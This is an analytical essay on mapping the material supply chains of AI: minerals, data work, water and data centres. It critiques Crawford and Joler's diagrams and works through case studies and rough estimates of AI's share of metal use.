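Components cross the ocean several times before they become an Echo. Citing a 2009 *Guardian* article, Crawford and Joler write that one container ship can emit as much pollution as 50 million cars. *Fifty Million To One*, a response to that article by the American environmental group NRDC, explains that the comparison covered only sulphur oxides, gases that come from sulphur in the fuel. The comparison assumed a large ship at sea for 280 days a year and a car that covers 15,000 kilometres.

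The comparison comes from James Corbett, a professor of marine policy at the University of Delaware. According to Old Salt Blog's *No sixteen large ships do no pollute more than all the cars*, he meant it as a thought experiment and compared the largest ship burning the dirtiest fuel with a car burning the cleanest.

CE Delft's *The basic facts* (2018), a fact-check by a Dutch environmental consultancy, explains why the sulphur gap was so large. European rules limited sulphur in road fuel to 0.001%, while the global limit for ships was 3.5%, which is 3,500 times as high. The consultants found the figure of 50 million cars plausible if the cars ran on very low-sulphur fuel. They also had to assume that ships burned fuel at the legal limit, though the average was about a percentage point lower. But the world's cars together emit two to four times as much carbon dioxide as all the world's ships.

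In 2020 the sulphur limit for ship fuel fell to 0.5%, a seventh of the previous limit. If the other assumptions are unchanged, the ship would now match about 7 million cars, so the figure of 50 million was out of date when Crawford repeated it in 2021. It was also too general, because both texts mention sulphur in the preceding sentence but then compare "pollution".

CE Delft doubted that comparing ships with cars was useful, and recommended comparing ships with other ways of moving cargo. The essay doesn't give the relevant number for the Echo, which would be the emissions from carrying one small speaker from the factory to a shop.

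### Connections without amounts

The diagram's main strength is connecting things people normally deal with separately. A labour inspector might look at the assembly plant, a privacy regulator at the voice recordings and an environmental agency at the mine, and none would have reason to consult the others. The diagram links all three to the same company's product.

The triangle is also useful because it makes the mapmaker ask the same questions at every stage: who works here, what they work on, who owns the result, and what goes to waste. Anyone could ask these questions about a different product.

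Crawford and Joler had both studied algorithms as "black boxes", systems whose workings outsiders can't inspect. The diagram led them to argue that the supply chain is a black box too. They mention that Intel needed more than four years to make sure its microprocessors contained no tantalum from the Congo, and they call their own drawing "only the barest anatomical outline".

The outline's biggest omission is quantities. The essay opens its account of materials with lithium from the Salar de Uyuni, a vast salt flat in Bolivia. It puts the lithium in a smartphone battery at less than eight grams and in a Tesla car at about seven kilograms, as much as in nearly 900 phones. Only a small share of the lithium from the salt flat goes into smart speakers, which the diagram doesn't show. In her book, Crawford gives 138 pounds (63 kilograms) for a Tesla Model S, nine times the essay's figure. By either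 figure, a car uses far more lithium than a speaker. Part of the difference between the two figures may come from weighing a lithium compound instead of the pure metal, but she doesn't say.

Dates are also a weakness. The diagram shows a product as it was around 2018, with figures from various earlier years, and people can easily drop the dates when they reuse those figures. The 2018 essay said that China produced 95% of the world's rare earth elements, a group of metals used in electronics, "in 2009", but the 2021 book says that China "supplies" 95%, without giving a year.

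The essay has about fifty notes, but they cover only the text, so a reader who doubts a link on the diagram between a smelter and a component maker has no source to check. The gutta-percha error shows that notes aren't enough unless someone checks them, but the notes did make it possible to trace the error.

The work also portrays the people along the chain as having little power to act. The diagram records what miners and factory workers suffer, but the essay hardly mentions unions, cooperatives or governments. For example, Crawford and Joler cite an article called "Bolivia Bets on State-Run Lithium Industry" for the size of the country's reserves, but they don't mention that the government wanted to control the lithium itself. Instead they retell an Aymara legend in which a grieving volcano's tears and breast milk form the salt flat. Some critics blame this sort of omission on the view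 from above, which shows the whole planet at a scale where people look very small.

### From one speaker to five centuries

Crawford's next work, *Atlas of AI*, is organised by topic rather than around a single product. Its chapters start with earth, labour, data and classification, and she describes places she visited. One is Silver Peak in Nevada, a town of about 125 people beside an underground lake of lithium brine. Another is an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where she noticed that many workers wore knee braces or wrist guards, and her guide pointed out vending machines stocked with painkillers. She writes that she aims to connect several systems and see how they work in relation to each other, rather than to make AI systems transparent.

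The mine Crawford visits at Silver Peak is in the same country as the technology companies, a few hours' drive from San Francisco, so it doesn't fit the picture of a rich North that takes materials from a poor South. Crawford still finds a colonial history there, which a map that coloured countries by income would miss. San Francisco grew rich on gold and silver from California and Nevada, land that the United States had taken from Mexico in 1848, and thousands of people lost their homes in the expansion.

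Crawford is also more explicit about colonialism than the 2018 essay was. She calls the old telegraph cables "a material product of colonialism" and writes that submarine cables still mark out the colonial networks. The media scholar Nicole Starosielski told Quartz that engineers laid new cables along old routes because they knew those routes were safe. A colonial pattern can therefore persist even if no one wants to preserve it, which is close to what Quijano meant by coloniality. In a note, Crawford calls the term "data colonialism" double-edged because it can hide the real and continuing harms of colonialism.

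A book has room for this kind of qualification, and Crawford revised some of the essay's claims. Besides the claim about the tree, she changed the typical time a seafarer spends on board from nine or ten months to almost six. However, the places she observes most closely are in the United States. She relies on a journalist's report for the tin miners of Bangka, so readers learn much less about how the miners see the island than about how Nevada looks to a visitor.

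Crawford and Joler returned to the large diagram in *Calculating Empires* (2023) and added a timeline, the most obvious omission from the Echo map. It runs from 1500 to the present and follows colonialism, militarisation, automation and enclosure (the conversion of shared resources into private property). The work is at least 24 metres long and 3 metres high, and museums can install it as a circle, as two facing walls or on the floor. The title of Quaranta's review, *A time panorama* (2024), is apt because visitors have to walk along the timeline to read it.

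Crawford and Joler can use a timeline to show whether a technique came before or after the empire that used it. This can rule out a proposed cause that came after its supposed effect, but it can't prove that a colonial practice led to a present one.

The artists are also more open about the limits of their work. In its account of *Calculating Empires*, Crawford's research project Knowing Machines calls any exhibition on this scale "incomplete" and "subjective". Two handmade books of the maps accompany the installation, and the artists leave pencils for visitors to write in them. According to Ars Electronica's *Grand Prize* page, the books will differ from place to place because each set records the comments of visitors there. This partly answers the complaint about local agency.

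So far, those people have mostly been Europeans. The artists list exhibitions in fifteen cities between November 2023 and June 2026, and twelve of those cities are in Europe. The others are Tokyo, Riyadh and Johannesburg. None of the fifteen is in Latin America, although Crawford and Joler cite Bolivian silver as one precedent.

In 2024, *Calculating Empires* won the European Commission's Grand Prize for artistic exploration and the Boghossian Foundation's international prize. In 2025 it won a Silver Lion at the Venice Architecture Biennale, where *From Cartography to Code* (Adonais, 2025) presented it as a "large scale visual manifesto". The Rijksmuseum Twenthe, a Dutch museum, bought one of six editions and planned to show it until January 2027 beside historical objects that appear in the chart, according to Artdaily's *Rijksmuseum Twenthe acquires Calculating Empires by Kate Crawford and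 Vladan Joler*. The prizes recognise the work's quality as art and as an argument, but they don't establish whether its many links are correct. A mistake like the 900,000 trees would be harder to find on a 24-metre wall than in a note.

*Cartography of Generative AI* (2024), by the Barcelona collective Estampa, returns to a single present-day system. It maps the software that produces text and images on request, so data sets, data workers and data centres matter more than they would for a smart speaker. This brings the map closer to how most people now use AI, but Estampa could not start from an object that can be taken apart, as Crawford and Joler could with the Echo. A text generator shares its chips, cables and power stations with many other services, so the mapmaker has to decide which of them to include.

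## Tracing a supply chain and deciding where it ends

Anyone who maps a text generator has to decide how much of the surrounding equipment to include, and this choice can change the result almost completely. A 2024 study by Adrien Berthelot and colleagues, cited in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, estimated that running one generative AI service for a year takes as much metal and mineral as making 5,659 smartphones. Nearly all of it was in users' devices and web servers, so counting only the specialised chips would have missed it.

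Researchers partly decide where a supply chain ends when they choose a concept to study it with. The usual concepts are the supply chain, the value chain, supply chain capitalism and the footprint.

### What each concept puts on the map

The capital of Querétaro, a state in central Mexico, is short of water. Valdivia (2024), in *The supply chain capitalism of AI*, reports that ten data centres were operating in the state and that companies planned 18 more, some of them to meet demand for AI.

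A supply chain map of one of these centres shows chips arriving from Taiwan and answers going out to users, and ends there. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2023) describes a supply chain as a linear set of tasks that ends with the consumer. The concept suits people who worry about shortages. Globaia's world map, for instance, highlights Spruce Pine in North Carolina because the supply of high-purity quartz depends on that one site.

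A value chain covers the same steps as a supply chain, but also what each participant adds and gets in return. Attard-Frost and Widder argue that a supply chain leaves out the money, information and know-how that flow in the opposite direction to the goods. A value chain map of Querétaro would follow subscription fees from users to the AI company, then to the data centre's owner and the chip designer, and would show how much of the money stays in Mexico. Such a map is hard to make because most contracts between companies are confidential.

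Writers use the two terms loosely. Attard-Frost and Widder complain that many studies of "AI supply chains" follow only the data and omit energy, water and minerals. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes such technical studies, which trace how one company's model ends up in a translation service that another company sells as part of its cloud. But Muldoon and colleagues include mines and waste dumps in their "supply chain", so readers have to check what a map covers, whatever its title. Foster adds that most work on AI value chains concentrates on how companies build models, with little on the industries that use them.

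The anthropologist Anna Tsing coined "supply chain capitalism" in 2009, with firms such as Walmart and Nike in mind, to describe chains of subcontractors that are legally independent but must still meet the chain's requirements. Valdivia applied the idea to AI, and Nvidia's *Form SD Specialized Disclosure Report* (2025) illustrates it well. Nvidia told the American financial regulator that it has no direct relationships with smelters and so no independent way of finding out where their ore comes from, but it also reported that it has asked suppliers to drop particular smelters. Nvidia can therefore cause a smelter to lose business without having a contract with it. A map of supply chain capitalism needs to show this kind of control as well as shipments.

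A footprint adds up what an activity uses or damages, wherever that happens. Ecologists devised the measure in the 1990s to express how much land a population needs to supply what it consumes and absorb its waste. Later versions count carbon dioxide, water or the mass of materials. In 2014 Moana Simas and colleagues extended the idea to "bad labour", which includes child labour, forced labour and damage to workers' health.

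A footprint can include people outside the supply chain. In October 2023, at a protest in Querétaro, Valdivia met Juan, from Maconí, an Indigenous community 150 kilometres away. Juan said people there made a four-hour journey every day to fetch water, carrying 10 or 20 litres if they could. Maconí would not appear on a supply chain map because it supplies nothing to the data centres. It is less clear whether it belongs in their footprint, since Juan blamed the shortage on a lack of rain and a mine, and Valdivia writes only that the capital's industrial parks could draw on Maconí's water in the future.

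### ChatGPT in four spheres

Muldoon and colleagues divide the AI supply chain into four spheres. Infrastructure consists of minerals, chips, software and data centres. Preparation covers data collection, model design and data work. Deployment is the sale and use of the finished model, and e-waste is what remains of the hardware.

Muldoon and colleagues tried the scheme on ChatGPT because more information was available about it than about other AI systems. Maps of other systems are therefore likely to have more gaps. They may also look different, since a Chinese company, for example, might send its data work to inland China instead of abroad.

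The links in the ChatGPT case rest on evidence of very different strength.

| Sphere | Link | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Nvidia chips in Microsoft's Azure computers | Press reports | Documented |
| Infrastructure | A training site in Iowa | A Microsoft executive's statement | Documented |
| Infrastructure | 30,000 GPUs to run ChatGPT | The research firm TrendForce, 2023 | Estimated |
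| Infrastructure | Software | OpenAI's statements on some packages, industry practice for the rest | Partly assumed |
| Infrastructure | Minerals | Nvidia's list for all its products | Inferred |
| Preparation | Text for GPT-3 | OpenAI's own paper | Documented, except for the origin of two book collections |
| Preparation | Text for GPT-4 and later models | Licensing deals, lawsuits and press reports | Mostly undisclosed |
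| Preparation | Data work at Sama in Kenya | *Time* magazine | Documented |
| Deployment | Other firms' products, such as Jasper's writing tool | No source | Asserted |
| E-waste | Discarded servers | Studies of data centres in general | Inferred |

Most documented links are ones that a company chose to announce or a journalist uncovered. OpenAI kept the training site secret at first, and outsiders learned of it because a Microsoft executive talked about it. Nobody had a similar reason to announce where the old servers went. Blank areas on a map like this show where nobody has published anything, and a lot may still happen there.

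OpenAI uses Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia lists the plants that process its metals, so some of those plants almost certainly supplied metal for OpenAI's chips. The list doesn't show which ones, because it also covers Nvidia's graphics cards for gaming laptops, its television boxes and its computers for cars.

The firms on the list, which Muldoon and colleagues call "mining companies", are smelters and refiners, and they may buy their ore from far away. Valdivia's map has a similar problem. According to its caption, Nvidia obtains tungsten from Brazil, gold from Colombia and tantalum from Kazakhstan, but Nvidia's *Conflict Minerals Report* for 2021 lists these countries as the locations of plants that process those metals. A reader of the map will probably picture a tantalum mine in Kazakhstan, but the list establishes only that a plant there handles tantalum.

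### Following the metal

Since no tool covers the whole chain, mapmakers combine several. Trade statistics are the easiest to get. Customs officials record what crosses a border, how much of it, and where it comes from and goes to. The United Nations collects these records in its Comtrade database, so anyone can look up how much nickel Madagascar sold to Japan in 2023. But the entries don't give the final use, so they don't distinguish nickel for a server from nickel for a saucepan. Data work barely shows up, because official classifications of trade and industry have no clear category for it.

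A teardown starts with the finished device. Falk, Corrêa and colleagues took apart the A100 and measured the amount of each element in it, which they could not have learned from customs records. However, refined tin looks much the same wherever the ore came from, so a teardown is little help in finding the mine. It also doesn't show what the factories used up or threw away while making the chip.

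Company filings list specific firms. American law requires listed companies to report on four "conflict minerals" (tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold) that may come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. For 2024, Nvidia asked 130 direct suppliers which smelters and refiners they used, and compiled a list of 246 plants. Thirty-nine of them bought at least some of their ore from the Congo or nearby countries. The law doesn't cover copper or silicon, although an A100 contains a lot of both.

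Nvidia admits that it cannot determine the origin of all four metals, and that the information it receives may be inaccurate, incomplete or fraudulent. Its report for 2021 lists well over a hundred countries and territories outside central Africa from which the metals "may have originated". The list presumably covers recycled metal, since it includes Monaco and the Cayman Islands, which are not known for mining. Other firms in the industry have the same problem. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, says it is many tiers removed from the smelters and depends on what its suppliers disclose.

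### Why the trail breaks at the smelter

Trellis, a business news site, describes a system of tagging ore from approved mines and sorting it into approved bags, which gives buyers a paper trail. But smelters can melt ore from several mines together, and it is then hard to work out which mine, or even which country, the metal came from.

Intel ran into this problem when it tried to check its processors. According to its white paper (Intel, 2023), in 2009 it asked suppliers whether they had a policy on conflict minerals, could trace the minerals to their source, and could name the smelters. The answers varied so much that Intel decided to go to the smelters itself. Some smelters had documents showing which country had shipped the ore, but not which country it had been mined in. The two countries can differ because smugglers take minerals, especially gold, across borders before selling them.

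Intel and its industry partners then gave up on following each piece of metal and began checking the plants that smelt it. An independent auditor examines how a plant buys and processes its ore, and plants that pass go on a public list. Electronics companies can ask their suppliers to use only plants on the list. This is manageable because there are far fewer of these plants than mines or component makers. In May 2022 the list had 262 plants for five minerals, and only 36 processed tantalum.

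The industry group wrote its first audit rules in 2010, for tantalum, and added rules for the other three metals in 2011. Intel met its target for tantalum in 2012 and for all four metals in 2013. By the time it announced this in January 2014, its staff had visited more than 60 smelters in 20 countries, according to ITSCI's *Starting Now, All Intel Microprocessors Are Conflict-Free* (2014).

A passed audit is an assessment of the plant and doesn't show which mine supplied material for a particular processor. It is also only as reliable as the paperwork that arrives with the ore.

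Crawford and Joler were about right that Intel's checks took four years, but Intel was not trying to exclude all Congolese tantalum. *Intel says its processors are now 'conflict-free'* (Svensson, 2014) reports that Intel had excluded minerals from mines held by armed groups but was still buying from the region when it was satisfied with who ran the mine. Intel also joined a project to obtain tantalum from conflict-free sources in the Congo.

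The difference matters to people who live there. Svensson mentions fears that the American law had in practice become an embargo on an area where millions of people live at subsistence level. According to ITSCI, a tracing scheme for minerals from the region, the tin industry association ITRI noted that many tungsten buyers were avoiding African material even when it was conflict-free. Avoiding a whole country is cheaper than sending staff to 60 smelters. A mapmaker who marks the Congo simply as a source of tainted ore may encourage more buyers to avoid it.

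Audits are also too narrow to answer the question most critical mapmakers ask. They were designed to check whether a smelter's purchases funded armed groups, and since 2019 they have covered a wider range of human rights abuses. But a smelter can pass without anyone working out how much of the metal's price reaches the miner or the producing country, which someone testing for extractivism would want to know.

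### Places and people

Satellite images can help document sites that their owners don't want to discuss. They show new pits, expanding ponds of lithium brine and data centres under construction, and comparing images from different years gives approximate dates. They don't show who buys the ore, or whether a data centre is training a model or storing photographs. They also don't show data work, which people do in ordinary offices and bedrooms.

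Web traffic can help to find those people. Analytics companies estimate how many visitors a website gets from each country, and heavy traffic from one country to a platform's login page suggests that workers live there. This method would probably detect workers in Argentina, where people log in to international platforms from home. It would miss much of the data work in Madagascar, where internet access is expensive and most people work in the offices of small local companies. Some Madagascans also share platform tasks among family and friends, so a single account may represent several people.

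Interviews are the best source on pay, working conditions and what people think of them. Valdivia's article could have covered water use in Querétaro without her three months of fieldwork in Mexico, but not the four-hour walk. However, people know their own part of the chain best. Someone who labels photographs may not know which company will use them, and Juan could describe a dry well but not prove what had dried it up. Researchers also tend to meet people who are willing to talk, for instance at a protest, and those people may not be typical.

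### Argentina and Madagascar

Paola Tubaro, a research professor at France's national research centre, drew on several of these sources for *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (December 2025). Most specialists study either mining or data work, but Tubaro looked at two countries that export both minerals and data work, and asked who bears the burdens.

Argentina has about a fifth of the world's lithium resources. It is the fourth-largest producer, after Australia, Chile and China, and the second-largest exporter of lithium to the United States. Economic instability has discouraged investors from building processing plants there, so Argentina mostly sells the raw material and is exposed to swings in its price, which fell after a peak in 2022. Argentina had 28 social conflicts over mining that year, more than Brazil but fewer than Chile or Mexico.

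American companies also buy data work from Argentina, mainly through online platforms. Many of the workers are university-educated men in their twenties and thirties who have another job. They do the tasks to earn dollars, which they can exchange on parallel markets at better than the official rate if they know how to use virtual wallets and cryptocurrencies. The platforms pay little and offer no labour protection. Tubaro concludes that people can do this work only while a local employer provides their benefits and security, and she calls the platforms free-riders. The Argentine state may also lose revenue if the dollars go untaxed.

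Madagascar is much poorer. Its nickel and cobalt come mostly from Ambatovy, a mine owned by a Japanese and a South Korean company. The mine is the largest foreign investment in the country's history. In 2023 Japan and South Korea bought about two thirds of Madagascar's nickel exports and almost half of its cobalt exports. Mining made up 32.2% of the country's exports in 2021 but only 4.8% of its economic output and 1.07% of government revenue. Almost half the population does not know how much mineral wealth the country has.

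Madagascar's data work goes mainly to France, its former colonial ruler. Nine in ten workers are under 35, three quarters have a degree and more than two thirds are men. Unlike the Argentines, most have an employer who pays a salary and provides a desk and a computer. But the jobs are often temporary, and the pay, which depends partly on performance targets, is low compared with the cost of living in the capital, Antananarivo. Many of the younger workers live with their parents, and those with children struggle to cover their expenses. Promotion is difficult because French clients keep control of the work or give the middle-management jobs to contractors in French-speaking North Africa.

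Tubaro's main finding is that employers in Argentina, and families and communities in Madagascar, pay part of the cost of AI data work. The argument is stronger for Madagascar, where a full-time job doesn't cover a person's living costs and someone else has to make up the difference. Even there, it would help to know how many graduates of the same age in other jobs also live with their parents. In Argentina, the platform saves money by not paying for benefits, but it isn't obvious that an evening of labelling costs the employer anything, because the employer pays for those benefits in return for work that the employee does anyway.

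Madagascar's data work follows an old colonial connection, helped by a shared language and similar legal institutions. Its nickel and cobalt go to two countries that never ruled it, one of which was a Japanese colony until 1945. Colouring both routes as colonial on a map would hide this difference.

Tubaro's study has several limits, most of which she acknowledges. She chose two countries that export both minerals and data work, so the study can't show how often the two go together elsewhere. She analysed no new primary data, although years of fieldwork inform her account, and she left out what happens to hardware at the end of its life. She also didn't measure how much lithium, nickel or labour goes into AI. Her footprint describes who is affected and where, whereas most footprints are numbers that people can compare. The study doesn't show that nickel from Ambatovy ends up in a computer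 that a French AI company uses, and it is a separate problem to decide how much of any mineral to attribute to AI.

AI developers could supply some of the missing numbers. Tubaro suggests that they report how many data workers they used, where the workers were, what instructions they received and what they earned, and that they give a description in words where exact figures are impossible.

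## Minerals, water and land

Many critical maps of AI show cobalt, tin, lithium and data centres, often as identical dots. These items differ in their supporting evidence and in their connection to AI.

### Cobalt and tin

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined about 76% of the world's cobalt in 2024, according to US Geological Survey estimates. Companies dig most of it from large pits in the south-east, and people working by hand dig the rest. The biggest producer, the Chinese company CMOC, owns 80% of the Tenke Fungurume mine, and the Congolese state mining company owns the other 20%. Most of the mine's profit therefore goes to China and a smaller part to the Congolese state, while hand diggers and people living near the region's pits bear much of the harm.

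*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) describes forced labour, child labour, low wages and poor ventilation in Congolese mines and others like them. These findings come from earlier reviews, while the paper's own research was a two-day workshop with experts in Europe. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* lists Congolese cobalt as a raw material of AI hardware, but not how much the hardware contains. Several papers may repeat what one human rights organisation saw at one mine, so the number of citations is a poor guide to how many times anyone visited a mine.

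Papers on AI also tend to treat Congo's cobalt mining and its conflict minerals as one problem. The minerals that have funded armed groups come mainly from the east of the country, roughly a thousand kilometres from the cobalt mines, and the American law on conflict minerals doesn't cover cobalt.

Tin from Bangka has a more direct link to chips, because every circuit board needs solder. Crawford draws on a journalist's report to describe the unlicensed divers, who take the physical risk while middlemen and PT Timah profit from the ore. The divers do this work because they earn money from it too, which a map showing only the danger would leave out.

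### Two Chilean campaigns about water

In *An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence*, Lehuedé (2024) compares people living near a planned data centre with people living near lithium mines. He did his fieldwork in Chile in March and April 2022.

Google planned a data centre in Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago. In 2019 a group of residents, most of them women, founded MOSACAT to oppose it. They had no technical training, but they read Google's environmental report and found that the data centre would use 169 litres of water per second in an area suffering from drought. Chile's president supported the project, and many younger residents were proud that Google had chosen their district. MOSACAT still got a question about the data centre into a non-binding local referendum, in which 49% voted against it and 38% in favour.

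By 2022 Google had committed to cooling the servers without water. Construction had not begun by December 2023. In 2024 a court partly reversed the permit, and Google said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design.

MOSACAT claimed on one of its posters that the data centre would use as much water in a day as the residents use in a year, and Lehuedé repeats the claim. This overstates the data centre's use by a factor of several hundred. At 169 litres per second, it would use 14.6 million litres a day, or about 180 litres for each of the 80,000 residents, which is roughly what a person in a city uses in a day. The data centre would still have needed an alarming amount of water, about as much as all the residents together.

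The lithium mines are in the Atacama Desert. Two companies, SQM (with Chilean and Chinese capital) and Albemarle (American), pump brine from under the salt flat into ponds and let the water evaporate. The companies profit, while the harm falls on the Lickan Antay, an Indigenous people whose villages surround the salt flat. Eighteen of their communities belong to the Council of Atacameno Peoples. A member of the Council's research team told Lehuedé that local people call the industry "water mining" and that it takes almost 2,000 litres per second. The communities put the total for all mineral extraction on the salt flat at 4,100 litres per second.

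The salt flat's ecosystem depends on the brine, although mining companies can fairly point out that people cannot drink it. Lehuedé reports that lithium extraction has reduced the numbers of flamingos and algarrobo trees and the diversity of microbes.

He found that both groups had chosen to fight over water rather than other issues. When he asked MOSACAT about working with digital rights organisations, one member replied that "water impresses people more quickly" than privacy does. People can imagine not being able to flush the toilet. Both groups knew how much water the companies took or planned to take, but not how much there was underground. MOSACAT asked for a hydrogeological study and didn't get one. In the Atacama, an environmental court acknowledged in 2019 that there was "scientific uncertainty" about the water available.

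Water is sacred to the Lickan Antay, and whole villages spend two or three days cleaning the irrigation channels in a ritual that also honours their ancestors and the mountains. Some elders therefore object even to the Council's own monitoring. They see no point in measuring the ponds if the pumping continues, and would rather close the ponds. The researcher, who grew up in one of the villages and has an engineering degree, wants to measure them and would welcome a map of the salt flat's water more than the elders would.

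Lehuedé acknowledges that AI was not central to either campaign. He makes the connection himself, arguing on ethical grounds that nobody should call a system intelligent or sustainable if supplying it disrupts how people live with water. He spoke to only six people at length (three members of MOSACAT in one interview, and three people in the Atacama), and he warns that others in their communities may disagree. His study is good evidence of how activists think, but its account of the flow of water relies on company documents and the groups' own figures.

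### A pipeline in Querétaro

In the Mexican city of Querétaro, Valdivia saw protesters using almost the same slogan as in Santiago, that this was looting, not drought. They had walked for five days from Maconí, the Indigenous community in the mountains where people fetch water on foot.

Their dispute with the state government began in 2006, before the data centres came. The government proposed to take water from Maconí's springs and promised drinking water and better infrastructure in return. The community signed, and the government built the Acueducto II, a 123-kilometre pipeline that carries almost 50 million cubic metres a year to the city and its industrial parks. Seventeen years later, according to Valdivia, the government had still not kept its promise and the springs were drying up. The industrial parks are therefore already using this water, although her introduction treats this as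 a future possibility.

The city's residents and factories both gain from the pipeline. American car makers came in the 2000s and the aerospace industry followed. A local group, Bajo Tierra Museo del Agua, calculated that industry's share of water use rose from 4% in 2003 to 40% in 2018. Data centres can't explain much of that rise, since most of their growth came later.

Valdivia did 16 interviews in Mexico and visited several data centres, but could not find out how much water they use. She also learned that some only store data and are not used for AI. The range of possible water use is very wide. Google's original plan for Cerrillos would have needed about 5.3 million cubic metres a year. Ten data centres like that would use all the pipeline's water, while ten air-cooled ones would use very little of it.

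Her fieldwork shows that the government sends Maconí's water elsewhere, but not that data centres caused the shortage. The length of the walk is also uncertain, because the villager she quotes says four hours a day, while she gives at least eight in her conclusion.

### How much of a mineral goes into AI?

For minerals, attribution can start from a simple formula:

AI's share = (hardware units per year × content per unit) ÷ world output per year

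The result for lithium is small by any count. Crawford and Joler put the amount at under 8 grams for a phone and about 7 kilograms for a Tesla. The car figure can be checked against plans for Thacker Pass, a mine in Nevada. Lipstein and Kneese (2026), in *US Critical Mineral Aggression Abroad Connected to Data Center Fights at Home*, write that the mine's first phase should yield 40,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate for 800,000 electric vehicles, or 50 kilograms per vehicle. Lithium makes up about 19% of the compound's weight, so each vehicle needs a little over 9 kilograms of the metal. Crawford's later figure of 63 kilograms is therefore plausible only as the weight of a compound.

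Lehuedé connects lithium to AI through phones and smart speakers, which collect data and run AI applications, though he notes that electric vehicles drive most of the demand for lithium. Even if all of the roughly 1.2 billion phones sold each year counted as AI hardware and contained the full 8 grams of lithium, they would need 9,600 tonnes, or 4% of the 240,000 tonnes mined worldwide in 2024. The real share is much lower because most phone use doesn't involve AI.

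Data centres need lithium too, for backup batteries. Lipstein and Kneese report that Google has installed 100 million battery cells in its data centres. If each contains about a gram of lithium, as a common laptop-type cell does, that makes 100 tonnes, enough for about 14,000 Teslas. That total, accumulated over several years, equals about 0.04% of one year's world output. Valdivia says in a note that lithium is not a key element of AI's supply chain, despite all that has been written about it, and she is clearly right about chips.

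Copper and tin are a better test because the chips' circuit boards and cooling parts contain both. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia sold about 200,000 AI cards in the first quarter of 2022 and more than a million in every quarter of 2025. Five million cards a year is a reasonable round figure.

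The content per unit comes from the A100 that Falk and colleagues dismantled. They estimated that 8,800 of these cards contain up to 7 tonnes of toxic elements, or 0.8 kilograms per card. Nearly all of this must be copper. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, applied the method to three base models and estimated 105.63 kilograms of copper, 1.56 kilograms of tin and about 5 kilograms of iron, silicon and nickel together. At the same proportions, a card with 0.8 kilograms of copper would contain about 12 grams of tin.

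| Mineral | Content per card | Five million cards | World mine output, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.8 kg | 4,000 tonnes | 23 million tonnes | 0.02% |
| Tin | 12 g | 60 tonnes | 300,000 tonnes | 0.02% |
| Tantalum | 1 g (assumed) | 5 tonnes | 2,100 tonnes | 0.2% |

The result for tantalum depends heavily on the size of the market, since a gram of tantalum is about ten thousand times as large a share of world output as a gram of copper. The one-gram figure is an assumption, so the last line is only an illustration.

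These shares are too low for AI as a whole. They leave out chips from Google, AMD and Huawei, the rest of the server, and the building with its cables and transformers. They are also based on the assumption that Nvidia's newer cards resemble one from 2020. *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes that there is little data on the materials in data centres built for AI, so nobody can estimate the missing materials with much confidence. Even if everything else contained fifty times as much copper as the cards, AI's share would be just under 1%.

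The formula also doesn't determine which AI company's footprint should include the metal. The Tucano developers' own training runs used very little, but including the base models would increase their footprint about a hundredfold. If every developer who builds on a model counted its copper in full, the total would soon exceed the amount mined, but leaving it out entirely would understate small developers' footprints.

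### The 5,659 smartphones

Berthelot, Jay and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Environmental Impact of Generative-AI Services Using an LCA-Based Methodology*, included everything a service needs, from training the model to the user's phone. (Life cycle assessment, or LCA, is a standard method for adding up a product's effects from mine to waste.) They compared a year of Stable Diffusion, an online service that makes pictures from written descriptions, with 5,659 smartphones.

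The comparison counts each metal according to how scarce it is relative to antimony, so a gram of gold counts for far more than a gram of iron. The year's total was 4.64 kilograms of "antimony equivalent", or 0.8 grams per phone.

Most of the metal depletion came from users' own devices. Berthelot and colleagues assigned the service a share of the impact of making each device, based on the time spent on the service. If someone uses a phone for three hours a day over three years, or about 3,300 hours, a five-minute visit to the site accounts for roughly 1/39,000 of the impact of making the phone. At that rate, 75 million visits account for about as much as making 1,900 phones. The number of visits comes from *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services*, a later article that extends the method. It attributes more than 85% of the metal depletion to users' devices and networks,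 and finds the effect of web hosting negligible.

Whether the phones should count depends on the question being asked. Berthelot and colleagues wanted to divide existing effects among the activities that share them, and their method is fair for that purpose, but it doesn't predict what would happen if Stable Diffusion closed. Most users would have bought their phones anyway, so closing the service would not have saved 1,900 phones, or 5,659. The specialised chips are different because companies buy them for AI.

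The study also underestimates the metal depletion caused by those chips. It uses a method designed for ordinary processors and describes the result as a lower bound. According to Morand and colleagues, almost all the metal depletion from an AI card comes from parts other than the processor and memory, such as the heat sink and circuit board, which a method for processors could easily miss. They estimate about 6 grams of antimony equivalent per card, as much as for seven phones by Berthelot's figures. For all the AI cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024, they estimate between 15.6 and 22.5 tonnes. The middle of that range corresponds to some 23 million phones, or about 2% of the phones sold in a year. These comparisons are rough because the two studies use different data.

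### When the share is small

Measured by tonnage, AI accounts for little of the mining of most metals, so a mapmaker who draws a thick line from a lithium pond to a chatbot is misleading people.

The usual reply, that the use of AI hardware is growing, is a stronger argument about the climate than about mining. Sales of Nvidia's AI cards rose about fivefold in less than three years, and Morand and colleagues point out that the cards add to other electronics rather than replacing them. But the number sold was roughly stable during 2025, and metal depletion per card has hardly changed since 2013, while carbon emissions per card have grown about fourfold. AI cards use 0.02% of tin output, so their use could grow fiftyfold and still be only 1% of today's output.

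An industry can depend on a material it uses only in small amounts. Chipmakers need little quartz by weight from the mines at Spruce Pine, but closing those mines would still harm them. Gallium, a metal used in some electronic components, creates a similar dependence because China produces nearly all of it. Whoever controls the source of such a material has power over those who need it.

Company responsibility is the strongest reason to keep the small flows on the map. The formula estimates how much mining would stop if AI disappeared, not whether a company profits from tin that somebody dived for in dangerous conditions. A company that does profit can't excuse it by showing that others bought more. Doing better would also cost little. Even at $50,000 a tonne, the tin in an AI card costs 60 cents, and the card sells for thousands of dollars. Nvidia could pay three times the market price for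 tin without its customers noticing, though getting the extra money past the middlemen to the diver would be harder.

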